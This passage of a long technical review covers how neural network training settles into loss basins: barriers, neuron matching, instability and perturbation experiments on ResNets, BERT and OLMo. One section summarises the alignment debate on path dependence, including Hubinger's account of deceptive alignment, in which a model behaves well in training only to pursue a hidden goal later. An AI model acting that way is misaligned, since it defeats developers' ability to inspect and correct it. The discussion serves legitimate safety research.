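| CIFAR-10, no barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-100, plain fine-tuning | 40.3 | 99.6 | 12.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, full method | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100, no barrier term | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |

The method works very well on CIFAR-10, where the network nearly ignores the box. It also keeps most of what it learned before, since a network trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean images reaches only 47.5 percent. Two published alternatives to plain fine-tuning, which retrain the last layer alone or before the rest of the network, still scored 66 and 73 percent on random pictures. On CIFAR-100 the method helps only partly. The network still does 28 points better with the cue, so Lubana and colleagues go too far in calling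 the resulting networks completely invariant to it.

Without the barrier term, the CIFAR-100 network behaves almost as it does after plain fine-tuning, so the term matters, but it may not work only by creating a barrier. The random blends come from a wide bell curve centred on the midpoint, and about a sixth of them fall in the fifth of the line nearest the new network. For those blends, the term trains something very close to the new network to do badly on images with cues. This would explain why the network trained on Dominoes without the invariance term learned to avoid the answer that the cue suggested. Its accuracy was 74.6 percent with no cue but only 28.2 percent with one.

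### Barriers between identical networks

The rule is false without its qualification about neuron order, because the swapped two-unit networks share every invariance but still have a barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues exclude such cases by applying the rule only when no reordering of neurons removes the barrier.

A barrier that survives matching may only mean that the matching method missed the right order of the neurons. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, trained five ResNet-20s of ordinary width from different starting weights and tested random blends of all five. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average 72 points less accurate than the networks themselves. Matching four of the networks to the first cut this drop to 26 points, and matching all five jointly cut it to 15. On CIFAR-100, the drop was 68 points without matching and still 41 with the joint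 method. The networks differed only in their random seeds, so it seems at least as likely that the matching was inadequate as that the five runs learned five different mechanisms.

Rescaling can also produce barriers, and these can remain even after reordering, as *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* shows under some additional assumptions. Lubana and colleagues disregard rescaled solutions because training with weight decay tends to keep the layers' weights balanced, so SGD reaches only a tiny fraction of these solutions. The same argument doesn't apply to reordered solutions, because random initialization makes every order equally likely.

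Starting both copies from a shared checkpoint avoids most of these difficulties, because they begin with the same neuron numbering and scale. The comparison is safer when the shared checkpoint comes later in training. Two ResNet-20s split at step 0 have the same starting weights, but a given neuron may well learn different things in each.

The conjecture also needs a list of factors fixed in advance. Otherwise, if two well-matched networks had a barrier but responded alike to every change of cue and picture, a defender could always say that they differ in some untested factor. A barrier is reasonable evidence that two networks work differently when the factors were chosen in advance and the networks share a late checkpoint, but it is weak evidence when the networks were trained from scratch.

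### Differences within one basin

The absence of a barrier is even less informative about mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues point out that any two solutions of a plain linear model connect, whatever inputs they rely on. Their argument about complexity also allows connected networks to use different but equally complex attributes. They expect this to be rare, because SGD would tend to learn both attributes at once.

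In *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2022) examined whole groups of connected networks by splitting one run into many branches, over 300 in one case, and testing random blends of all the finished branches. When the split came late enough, almost every blend had a lower training loss than the nearest finished network. Moving the same distance from that network in a random direction almost always raised the loss. They found this for ResNet-20 and a small LeNet on CIFAR-10, and for a network that learned to reproduce a recording of Bach.

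They then counted the training images that every network in a group classified correctly. For LeNet, which fits its training data imperfectly, this count was far lower than the number a single network classified correctly on average. The count of images that every network in all the groups classified correctly was lower still. They concluded that whether networks can be interpolated is only loosely related to whether they compute similar functions, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the conclusion.

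The counts show that connected networks can differ on individual images, but they overstate how much, because the share of images that every network gets right falls as the group grows. Ten networks that are each 95 percent accurate and make independent mistakes would all be right on only 60 percent of the images. The number common to all groups can't be higher than the number common to any one group, so comparing the two doesn't show that networks from different basins differ more. ResNet-20 fits its training data almost perfectly, and its branches agreed on more than 99 percent of the images.

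Lion and colleagues measured diversity more practically, by the accuracy gained from averaging the predictions of several networks (an ensemble). They compared ensembles of five networks from separate basins with ensembles of five copies split from one run after it became stable. They also tried to bring knowledge from other basins into a single basin through distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs. Each copy started from the same stable checkpoint and trained with a loss that gave a weight of 0.8 to imitating a network from a different basin and 0.2 to the correct labels. The copies remained connected, including in blends of all five.

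These are their accuracies for ResNet-20, in percent. The gain is the ensemble's accuracy minus that of its average member.

| Data and ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, separate basins | 73.4 | 78.2 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-100, one basin | 73.5 | 75.9 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, one basin, distilled | 75.3 | 77.6 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, separate basins, distilled | 75.2 | 78.4 | 3.2 |
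| TinyImageNet, separate basins | 55.4 | 62.9 | 7.5 |
| TinyImageNet, one basin | 55.8 | 59.8 | 4.0 |
| TinyImageNet, one basin, distilled | 58.7 | 62.6 | 3.9 |
| TinyImageNet, separate basins, distilled | 58.7 | 63.3 | 4.6 |

Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough diversity to nearly match an ordinary ensemble, although training doesn't find it without help from other basins. Their results suggest that one basin holds a good deal of diversity, but probably less than several. Distillation improved the single-basin ensembles by making their members more accurate, but it didn't increase the gain from combining them. On CIFAR-100, that gain was about 70 percent of the gain for other ensembles with equally accurate members, and on TinyImageNet it was about 85 percent. The distilled ensembles were further behind for vision transformers, a newer kind of image network.

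### What connected networks share internally

Connected networks can disagree about individual images, but they must have something in common for their blends to work. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, looked for it in the features, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They found that the features of a blend were close to a blend of the features:

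$$c\, f^{(\ell)}(W_\alpha) = \alpha f^{(\ell)}(W_1) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(W_2),$$

where $f^{(\ell)}$ is the output of layer ℓ and c is a positive scaling factor, usually close to 1. They call this layerwise linear feature connectivity.

They tested it on fully connected networks, VGG-16 and ResNets, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Some pairs were copies split early in training, and others were separately trained networks with matched neurons. In nearly every layer, the two sides of the equation pointed in almost the same direction. The features of the two original networks did not, so the result can't be explained by the networks being nearly identical. The equation did not hold for separately trained networks without matched neurons.

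When the condition holds in the last layer, it limits the error along the line. If both networks give the right class the highest score, any weighted average of their scores does too, so a blend can be wrong only where at least one of the networks is wrong. If each network has 8 percent error, their blends have at most 16 percent. The condition also helps explain why blends often beat the networks they come from, as in the experiments by Yunis and colleagues. Averaging the weights then has roughly the same effect as averaging the outputs, so a blend gets some of the benefit of an ensemble.

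Zhou and colleagues traced the pattern to two conditions. The first is that relu acts on the two networks' inputs as if it were linear, which is true when each unit is on in both networks or off in both. Lubana and colleagues had arrived at the same requirement in their appendix. The second concerns the weights V of a layer and the features H that enter it. Multiplying out the blend of the two networks gives

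$$V_\alpha H_\alpha = \alpha V_1 H_1 + (1-\alpha) V_2 H_2 - \alpha(1-\alpha)(V_1 - V_2)(H_1 - H_2).$$

The last term is the error that blending introduces. Suppose a weight is 3 in one network and 1 in the other. If the incoming feature is 2 in both, the midpoint gives 2 × 2 = 4, which is also the average of the two outputs, 6 and 2. If the feature is 2 in the first network and 0 in the second, the midpoint gives 2 × 1 = 2, but the average of the outputs, 6 and 0, is 3. Zhou and colleagues found that this term was very small in connected networks, even though both the weights and the features differed considerably. The features evidently differ in directions where the differences in weights have little effect.

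This may also explain why both of the fast matching methods in *Git Re-Basin* work. Weight matching shrinks the error term by making $V_1 - V_2$ small, and matching neurons by their responses shrinks it by making $H_1 - H_2$ small. Zhou and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and they did not explain why training should produce the two conditions in unmatched copies.

Networks can meet both conditions and still implement different strategies. The two-unit networks that compute x and |x| have the same hidden features and differ only in one output weight, so $H_1 - H_2$ is zero for every input. Interpolating between the two networks therefore interpolates their features exactly, even at x = −1, where their outputs differ.

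## 2022–2023: The alignment debate over path dependence

The 100 copies of BERT performed similarly on ordinary test examples, but some followed a bad heuristic much more strictly than others. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry about a more dangerous version of this problem. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a model that has some goal of its own and behaves well during training only so that it can pursue that goal later. During training, it would act just like a model with the goals its developers intended, so they couldn't tell from its behavior which one they had.

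The answer would depend on which solutions training favours among those that fit the data equally well. If a run commits to one of them early, developers might be able to identify it, and perhaps change it, while the model is still simple.

### Two scenarios for training

Hubinger considered two scenarios. If path dependence is high, runs that fit the training data equally well can produce very different models, depending on the route each run took. If it is low, similar training processes all arrive at essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

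His evidence for high path dependence was the BERT copies and reinforcement learning (training by reward), where the same set-up can succeed on one run and learn almost nothing on the next. His evidence for low path dependence included grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic makes little progress for a long time and then finds the exact algorithm. He also cited Mingard and colleagues, who compared the chance of reaching a solution by gradient descent with the chance of getting it by drawing random weights until some fit the data. The two were similar, which suggests the details of the descent matter little.

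This evidence for low path dependence is weaker than it looks. If both of Mingard's methods give a solution a 12 percent chance, they agree perfectly, but only about one run in eight ends there. An audience member also pointed out that the grokking in Hubinger's example disappears without weight decay, so even that convergence depends on a training setting. Hubinger leaned only slightly towards low path dependence, and he allowed for intermediate cases in which early training predicts the result and similar runs also agree.

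He expected deception in both scenarios, for different reasons. With high path dependence, he asked how many steps lead to each kind of model and how much each step improves performance. He argued that once a model understands how it is being trained, extending a crude goal into a long-term one takes only one short step, and the model then has a reason to do whatever training rewards. With low path dependence, he asked which model is simplest to specify. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal, while an aligned one must encode what its developers want. Robert Kirk, a PhD student at University College London, doubted that the step to a long-term goal was so easy, since the model must first be able to plan that far ahead.

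### Eight claims under one name

A few weeks later, Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger published *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), which defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. They split it into eight claims that could be true or false separately, though they guessed, without proof, that the eight tend to go together. Experiments on basins bear on some of them much more than on others:

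| Claim | Meaning | What basin experiments can show |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across runs | Different random seeds give different models | Whether weights end in different basins; behavior needs a diagnostic set |
| Sensitivity to the set-up | Slightly different training recipes give different models | Little so far, since copies usually share their settings |
| Distinct clusters | Models fall into a few types, with nothing in between | Whether the weights form clusters |
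| Stable clusters | A run joins a cluster early and stays there | Whether ordinary noise can still change the basin |
| Mid-training prediction | Inspecting a half-trained model reveals its final properties | When the basin is fixed, but not how to recognize it |
| Early interventions | A brief early change alters the final model | Little, unless researchers make such a change |
| Survival of circuits | Parts learned early keep doing the same job | Nothing directly |
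| No closed-form rule | Predicting the outcome requires following training step by step | Almost nothing |

Hebbar and Hubinger illustrated distinct clusters with imagined models that each answer five related questions all "yes" or all "no", never a mixture. The BERT models don't fit this example well, because most of the variation in their HANS scores was within one cluster. Basins can be distinct even when the strategies in them differ only by degree.

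The claim about stable clusters predicts that the effect of a small change to the weights fades, while a large enough change moves the run permanently into another cluster. Instability analysis tests the first prediction, using a new data order to change the weights. ResNet-20 passes this test from step 2,000 onwards. But Hebbar and Hubinger pictured the run returning to the centre of its valley, whereas the copies of ResNet-20 stay connected but finish far apart, so their strategies could still change.

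Of these early experiments, Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning at a high learning rate comes closest to a large nudge. But they had also removed the artificial cue from the training images, so their experiment doesn't show what a nudge alone would do.

Lock-in alone does not let researchers predict mid-training how a model will turn out. If instability analysis shows that a run has settled by step 2,000, its basin is fixed, but researchers looking at the network at that step may not be able to tell what kind of model it will become. To test whether they can, they would have to measure something in many half-trained models and check whether it predicts their final scores on a diagnostic set. Juneja and colleagues suggested a version of this test but did not try it.

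A commenter on the post proposed another version, using five training runs each of two sizes of GPT-2, an older language model. Stanford researchers had released 600 checkpoints for these runs. The idea was to look for abilities that one half-trained model had and another lacked, then check whether the difference remained at the end of training.

A circuit is a group of parts in a network that together carry out one computation. Measuring a barrier doesn't involve examining a network's circuits, so it can't show whether they survive. Bhaskar and colleagues looked inside BERT and found a result that complicates the claim. The attention heads behind the heuristic survived, but the model's HANS accuracy still rose a great deal, so testing its behavior halfway through training would have been misleading.

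Hebbar and Hubinger also asked whether consistency over time and consistency between runs tend to exclude each other. The two can coexist for basins, since LeNet on MNIST has both, at least when the copies share their starting weights.

One reason they give for expecting low path dependence is that many low-loss paths may connect dissimilar solutions. Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues found such paths in 2018, but they already had both endpoints when they searched. SGD follows the local slope of the loss, so there is no particular reason to expect it to move along a level path to a different solution. The existence of these paths is therefore only weak evidence that runs will converge.

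### What depends on the answer

Path dependence would be useful in practice because a check made early in training might still hold later. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of a question-answering model whose honesty developers can confirm only while it is below a certain level of intelligence. That confirmation remains useful after the model improves if the model's properties persist, but not if later training replaces the relevant circuits.

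Hubinger also argues for inspecting models before they become deceptive, when they have no reason to hide their goals. At that stage, a model may have only a rough substitute for the intended goal. In one experiment, a game-playing agent that always found its coin at the edge of the screen learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Developers who detect such a substitute early could try to correct it. Hubinger expects that correcting a model after it becomes deceptive would mostly teach it to hide its goal better.

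The best time to check a model may not be the best time to intervene. Checks are unreliable before lock-in because ordinary training noise can still change the outcome, but after lock-in an intervention may have to be strong to have any lasting effect. Developers who find a problem after lock-in might do better to return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain from there.

Persistence also helps only with properties the network already has, and ResNet-50 still lacked much of its final accuracy when it became stable. Hebbar and Hubinger worry in particular that general-purpose reasoning circuits might develop late in training and replace many earlier circuits. They also warn that training a model against bad behavior halfway through might add only a shallow patch that later training erases.

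The drawback of high path dependence is that outcomes would vary more between developers. One company might find a recipe that produces a safe model, and another might copy it with small differences and get an unsafe one. Hebbar and Hubinger mention that a close link between alignment and capability could limit this danger, because a change that ruined alignment would also ruin capability, and the company would notice.

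High path dependence would also make it harder to rely on a general tendency of training, such as one toward the smallest circuit that does the job. Training might never find that circuit if no sequence of useful steps leads to it.

### Disputes in the comments

Readers of the post disagreed about the evidence and about what the term should cover. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue repeated patterns, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If the text contains "A B" and then "A" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B". It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records the word that came before each word.

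One commenter took these heads as evidence against path dependence because they form suddenly and at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes and designs. The commenter added that the research hadn't covered every design, and that the timing seemed very sensitive to how a model encodes the position of each word.

The induction-head result is good evidence that different training runs learn some of the same things. But copying a repeated pattern is useful in almost any text, and there may be few other ways to do it as well. Runs could all learn it and still differ where two rules fit the training data equally well, as with the BERT models. Another commenter suggested that path dependence could be low for the loss but moderate to high for particular behaviors and internal features, which would fit both findings.

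Someone else offered to bet that most current designs have basically no path dependence, since researchers can usually replicate one another's results. A reply described a small network, with 500 units per layer, trained on toy data. Penalizing large weights for about the first 100 steps changed the network's decision boundary, and the change lasted at least 5,000 more steps. The first commenter didn't dispute this but wouldn't call it path dependence if nearly all ordinary runs end in the same place without such an intervention. The two were discussing different claims from the list of eight. A deliberate early change can have a lasting effect even if ordinary runs vary little, and instability analysis tests only the ordinary variation.

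Kirk objected to asking whether the world has high or low path dependence. He argued that path dependence is a property of a particular training process, and that some processes probably have much more of it than others. Someone replied in agreement, adding that developers could then choose the amount of path dependence. Later work on image classifiers supports Kirk, since Altıntaş and colleagues could often remove a barrier by changing the learning rate or adding warm-up. Kirk also pointed out that low path dependence is much harder to prove than high. A single clear difference between two runs shows that a process is path-dependent, but proving that it isn't requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically every input.

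A commenter also predicted that the path dependence most important for safety will arise when a model's behavior influences its later training data. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model rewarded for a few lucky answers will produce more answers like them and then learn from those. Plain next-word prediction lacks this feedback because it uses text that people have already written. The basin experiments on image classifiers and BERT also used fixed datasets, so they provide little evidence about this kind of path dependence.

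### Kirk's argument about large language models

In July 2023, Kirk applied the results on linear connectivity to one training process, the supervised fine-tuning of large language models. By path dependence he meant only sensitivity to data order and initialization. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fine-tuned copies that are linearly connected use similar mechanisms, and copies with a barrier between them use different ones.
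2. Copies are more likely to be connected if their base model was pretrained until it was close to convergence, the point where more training would hardly lower the loss.
3. The largest language models stop far from convergence, because their developers have enough text to use each piece only once.
4. Fine-tuning these models is therefore probably path-dependent, so different runs will generalize differently.

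To support the second premise, he contrasted BERT with RoBERTa and T5, which had much longer pretraining. He also cited model soups, in which researchers fine-tune many copies of a model and average their weights. This can work only if the averaged model has a low loss, and it worked for RoBERTa and for heavily pretrained image models.

He suggests this happens because a pretrained model contains many features that could help with the new task, and longer pretraining makes one set of them stand out, so every fine-tuning run uses that set. Longer pretraining would also take the model deeper into a basin that the new task probably shares.

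Kirk presented this as speculation and said that experiments could definitely test it. He had written it in about two hours, though he had thought about it for longer.

If Kirk is right, two base models with the same pretraining loss could behave differently when fine-tuned. A smaller model trained for longer on more text, such as Chinchilla or LLaMA, would give more consistent fine-tuning results than GPT-3 or PaLM, which were larger and trained on less text for their size. But the results could be consistently bad, and developers would be less able to steer the model. Developers who plan to inspect several fine-tuned models and reject the dangerous ones also need runs that differ, because if the runs are all alike, they may have to reject every model. When a reader asked whether enough pretraining would make it impossible to leave a basin, Kirk replied that this might be true at low learning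 rates, but that a high enough rate could always push a model out.

The first premise is only half supported. Lubana and colleagues conjectured that a barrier implies different mechanisms, and Kirk needs this half for his conclusion about large models. The other half, that connected copies use similar mechanisms, is doubtful because networks in the same basin can follow different strategies. More pretraining might therefore remove the barriers between fine-tuned copies without making them generalize similarly.

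The third premise relies on the number of passes through the data, which is a poor measure of convergence. A model trained for one pass over a huge text dataset can take more training steps than one trained for many passes over a small dataset. Comparing a large model with BERT would require knowing how quickly each was still improving when its pretraining stopped.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Kirk treated RoBERTa as a case where fine-tuned copies are connected, but Juneja and colleagues had found barriers between them, though no clear clusters. BERT, RoBERTa and T5 also differ in more than the length of their pretraining. Qin and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing earlier and later checkpoints of the same model, and their results support Kirk.

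He also cited an OpenAI text-summarization project in which researchers trained 3 to 10 copies of a model for scoring summaries and got better results by keeping the best one. But choosing the best of several noisy runs helps even when the runs differ only slightly, so this result shows little about the models' mechanisms. In 2025, Kwok and colleagues reported that more pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable, the opposite of what the second premise predicts.

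## 2025: Changing a single weight at a chosen moment

Instability analysis can show that two copies split at step k end in different basins, but not why. The copies get different batches at every step after the split, so the network at step k may be very sensitive, or it may be fairly robust and the copies drift apart only because thousands of small differences add up. The method also tests only one size of disturbance, the SGD noise that the training settings produce. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok and colleagues avoided both limits by training two copies on exactly the same batches and making one measured change to the weights of one copy.

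Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, had already trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 twice with all the randomness fixed, changing one weight in the first layer of one run by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three epochs, one network had 41 percent accuracy and the other 31 percent, though both finished at about 90 percent. Over many runs, this one-bit change made the finished networks vary nearly as much as all the usual sources of randomness combined.

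Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically for some time before introducing randomness. Introducing it at epoch 50 of 500 hardly reduced the variation in final accuracy, and later starts reduced it only gradually. This doesn't necessarily contradict early lock-in, because they compared accuracy and predictions, not barriers. In the 2020 experiments, for example, copies of ResNet-20 disagreed on about as many images when they shared a basin as when they didn't.

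### One change, then identical training

The procedure of Kwok and colleagues has five steps:

1. Choose a starting network, either randomly initialized or pretrained.
2. Train it for t steps.
3. Copy it, and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end on the same batches, in the same order, with the same random crops and flips.
5. Measure how different the two finished networks are.

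Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the last digits of the result. Kwok and colleagues therefore switched on deterministic computation and confirmed that two copies with no perturbation finish identical. The final weights then depend only on the weights at step t, so if the copies end in different basins, the single change at step t must be responsible.

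The perturbed copy starts from

$$W'_t = W_t + \sigma\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is about as large as the network's weights were at initialization. Setting σ to 0.01 therefore means a change of about 1 percent of the initialization scale. To get a sense of the smallest setting, σ = 0.0001, take a unit with 288 inputs. Its weights start at a typical size of √(2/288), or about 0.083, and the perturbation moves each of them by about 0.000008.

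The direction of ε also matters, so they tried two kinds of perturbation. The batch perturbation is a rescaled gradient from one extra batch of training images, which amounts to one additional training step of a chosen length. It tests the directions that training is likely to take. The Gaussian perturbation, drawn at random from the distribution used to initialize the network, tests directions in general.

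The 2025 study measured the barrier in training loss, using the formula that subtracts the straight line between the endpoints' losses. Its numbers can't be compared directly with those from 2020, which were rises in error, but it reports that barriers in test error followed the same trends.

### A threshold that rises during training

The main experiment used a ResNet-20 with about a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At step 0, a perturbation of 0.01 percent of the initialization scale produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied it to fewer and fewer weights. Changing just one still produced a barrier, even though the change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. So fixing the initialization and the data order doesn't ensure that such a network reaches the same basin twice unless the computation is also deterministic.

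This extreme sensitivity fades quickly. The same perturbations applied at step 125, or 0.5 percent of the way through training, left much smaller barriers. The network had seen only 16,000 images by then, about a third of one pass through the data, and the learning rate was still rising through its 500-step warm-up. At the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10 percent of the initialization scale left a barrier.

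The smallest perturbation that can send a run to a different basin therefore grows throughout training. Instability analysis places lock-in at the step where this threshold exceeds ordinary SGD noise. A run with less noise could lock in earlier even if its thresholds were the same, and a large enough perturbation can still move a run to a different basin after lock-in, as Hebbar and Hubinger had predicted.

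Kwok and colleagues repeated instability analysis on a ResNet-20 and compared the results with those of a single perturbation as large as one step of SGD noise. The single perturbation produced lower barriers. If it can move a network to another basin, the network will therefore be unstable to ordinary SGD noise as well, but a network that is stable to the single perturbation may still be unstable under continuing noise.

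Near the start, batch and Gaussian perturbations both led to high barriers, so the early instability depends on the network's state rather than on the direction of the perturbation. Later in training, the network tolerated Gaussian perturbations better than batch ones. This makes sense because a gradient points where the loss changes fastest, while the loss barely changes along most random directions in a space of a million dimensions. Kwok and colleagues warn that findings based on training noise may not carry over to other kinds of disturbance. For example, a developer can't use the lock-in steps from 2020 to work out how large a deliberate edit to the weights would have to be.

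### Different functions or reordered neurons

Changing one weight might produce a network that learns the same things but with its neurons in a different order. To test this, Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching from *Git Re-Basin* to the pairs of trained networks, but it didn't lower the barriers at all.

They infer that the instability leads to real differences in function, and consider it unlikely that a better permutation exists. Weight matching usually lowers the barrier between networks with different initializations at least somewhat, even where methods that need more compute do better, so its complete failure on networks with the same initialization needs another explanation.

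I think that argument is weaker than it looks, though it isn't empty.

Networks with different initializations have their neurons in unrelated orders, so almost any sensible matching is an improvement. Copies that share their starting weights begin with their neurons in matching order, which may leave less for the method to repair. The remaining barrier could reflect a difference in function, or it could be the kind that matching generally fails to remove between ResNets of ordinary width. Without successful matching, a barrier isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, since *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports large barriers between all pairs of 50 unaligned models that compute equivalent functions.

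In a 2024 workshop version, Kwok and colleagues conjectured that a network's sensitivity is related to how easily its neurons change order relative to another network's. The later experiments gave little support for this. In ResNets, matching moved more neurons in the pairs with higher barriers, but the correlation was weak. In the transformers, including BERT, matching left the neurons in their existing order.

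The other evidence for a difference in function comes from the networks' internal features. Kwok and colleagues ran 1,000 images through both networks and recorded the output of the last block of layers. For each network, they measured how similar those features were for every pair of images. They then compared the two sets of similarities as an angle, which is 0 when the networks' features are equivalent and π/2 when they have nothing in common. Reordering neurons doesn't change the angle.

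The angle was larger for earlier and larger perturbations, and rose with the barrier. Ensembles of the original and perturbed networks were more accurate when the angle was larger, which suggests that the networks made different mistakes. But the gain was under two percentage points and didn't appear in vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

Given these results, renumbering of neurons alone probably doesn't explain the whole divergence. The results are weaker evidence about generalization strategies, because two networks can build different features and still follow the same rule. Kwok and colleagues didn't test the networks on a diagnostic set. Even pairs with no barrier had an angle above zero.

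### Warm-up, width and other settings

Kwok and colleagues repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with one setting changed at a time. They summarize the effects differently in different parts of the paper:

| Change | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up over 20% of training instead of 2% | more stable | – |
| 8 layers instead of 20, but wider | more stable | – |
| Adam instead of SGD | less stable | less stable |
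| Batches of 512 instead of 128 | more stable | less stable |
| Weight decay | less stable | slightly more stable |

The poster by Kwok and colleagues agrees with the main text on batch size and weight decay, but the contradiction leaves both effects uncertain. Different training lengths also complicate the comparison of batch sizes. Kwok and colleagues trained each network until its loss was low enough, which took 10,000 steps with large batches and 25,000 with small ones. A perturbation 0.5 percent of the way through training therefore came at step 50 with large batches and step 125 with small ones.

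The effects of Adam and of the network's shape are clearer. In the plots of Kwok and colleagues, the highest barriers were roughly 20 with Adam, 4 with the standard settings and 2 with the shallow, wide network. The team suggests, but didn't test, that wide, shallow networks are stable because they train more like an infinitely wide network, whose output behaves like a linear function of its weights.

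Combining the shallow, wide network with the longer warm-up gave more stability than either change alone, but no setting removed the instability at step 0. Kwok and colleagues call instability near initialization universal, which is too strong, because LeNet on MNIST was stable from step 0 even under continuing SGD noise, normally a harder test than one perturbation. Summers and Dinneen also found that a one-bit change has almost no effect on a single-layer network, whose loss has no separate valleys.

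### Fine-tuning image models

Kwok and colleagues also used the method on pretrained networks to study how the length of pretraining affects the sensitivity of fine-tuning.

They pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 for 75,000 steps, saved checkpoints along the way, and fine-tuned each one on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps. They also ran the experiment with the datasets swapped. More pretraining made these networks far more stable. From checkpoints in the first 2 percent of pretraining, the highest barriers were about 1.5 when fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and 4 when fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. From checkpoints at 30 percent or later, the highest barriers were about 0.04 and 0.2.

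An appendix gives exact figures for smaller perturbations. These are for fully pretrained networks perturbed at the first step of fine-tuning:

| Pretraining and fine-tuning data | Perturbation (% of initialization scale) | Final distance between copies | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 39.41 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 39.46 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 1 | 40.41 | 0.00 |
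| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 67.98 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 68.05 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 1 | 70.73 | 0.01 |

Making the perturbation a thousand times larger increased the final distance between the copies by only 3 or 4 percent. Even the smallest perturbation left them far apart, though in what looks like the same basin, so its effect on the weights didn't fade the way Hebbar and Hubinger had pictured.

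Kwok and colleagues had no intermediate checkpoints for vision transformers, so they fine-tuned four finished models on CIFAR-100. Two of the models had the same size and the same original pretraining, but one had then been trained further on ImageNet. That model's barriers were about ten times as high as the other's, so extra training on images doesn't always bring stability. This is a single comparison, however, and the extra training used different data from the original pretraining, so the length of training may not explain the difference.

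### Fine-tuning language models

For language models, Kwok and colleagues used MultiBERT, a set of repeated BERT pretraining runs with saved checkpoints. They fine-tuned checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 on each of five tasks. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question; in RTE, whether one text entails another; in MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases; and in SST-2, whether a text is positive or negative. The fifth task was CoLA, the grammar task from the 2022 experiments.

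Perturbations early in fine-tuning consistently produced larger barriers than later ones, as in the image models. But more pretraining didn't consistently improve stability. On QNLI and RTE, the barriers were largest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining. Barrier size also depended on the task. The highest barriers were around 6 on QNLI, while those on CoLA were negligible, at about 0.01 or below.

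Kwok and colleagues suspect that the final checkpoint had overfitted to its pretraining text and become brittle. They point out that before any fine-tuning, it was less accurate than the earlier checkpoints on these two tasks:

| Task | Pretraining steps | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 20,000 | 54% | 84% |
| QNLI | 200,000 | 52% | 89% |
| QNLI | 2,000,000 | 44% | 91% |
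| RTE | 20,000 | 53% | 64% |
| RTE | 200,000 | 53% | 64% |
| RTE | 2,000,000 | 47% | 66% |

The accuracies before fine-tuning are poor evidence for this. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50 percent, and the final checkpoint's loss of 0.70 on each is almost the same as the 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) that guessing gives. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate of the three on both tasks, though it was less stable.

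The same trend appeared in OLMo-1B, an openly released language model with about a billion weights. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of pretraining text. Later checkpoints led to higher barriers, as did earlier perturbations. The highest barriers were around 10, which is the loss a model would get by guessing evenly among 22,000 possible next tokens.

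These results count against Kirk's premise about longer pretraining, which Qin and colleagues' results had supported. Neither side has much evidence. Kwok and colleagues averaged only two runs per fine-tuning setting, and they scaled every perturbation to the weights at initialization. If the weights grow or shrink during pretraining, the same perturbation changes them by a different proportion at each checkpoint.

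Large barriers after a perturbation also don't mean that ordinary fine-tuning would produce them. Kwok and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that pretrained networks learn different solutions only after changes much larger than ordinary random effects. Ordinary fine-tuning did leave barriers between the BERTs of 2022, but each of those started with its own random classifier head, whereas the two copies here always started with the same one.

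### Distance, barriers and chaos

The paper takes its title from chaos theory, and researchers often call the first stretch of training its chaotic phase. In the strict sense, chaos requires nearby paths to separate exponentially. The gap after t steps is then roughly

$$\lVert W'_t - W_t \rVert \approx \lVert W'_0 - W_0 \rVert\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where λ is called the largest Lyapunov exponent.

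Gradient descent gives a reason to expect this. If the loss has curvature h in some direction and the learning rate is η, one step multiplies a small gap in that direction by 1 − ηh. Where the surface curves downwards, h is negative and the gap grows. With η = 0.1 and h = −0.5, the factor is 1.05 per step, and after 100 steps the gap is about 130 times as large. The gap also grows if h is greater than 2/η, because the factor is then below −1 and each step reverses the gap and makes it larger.

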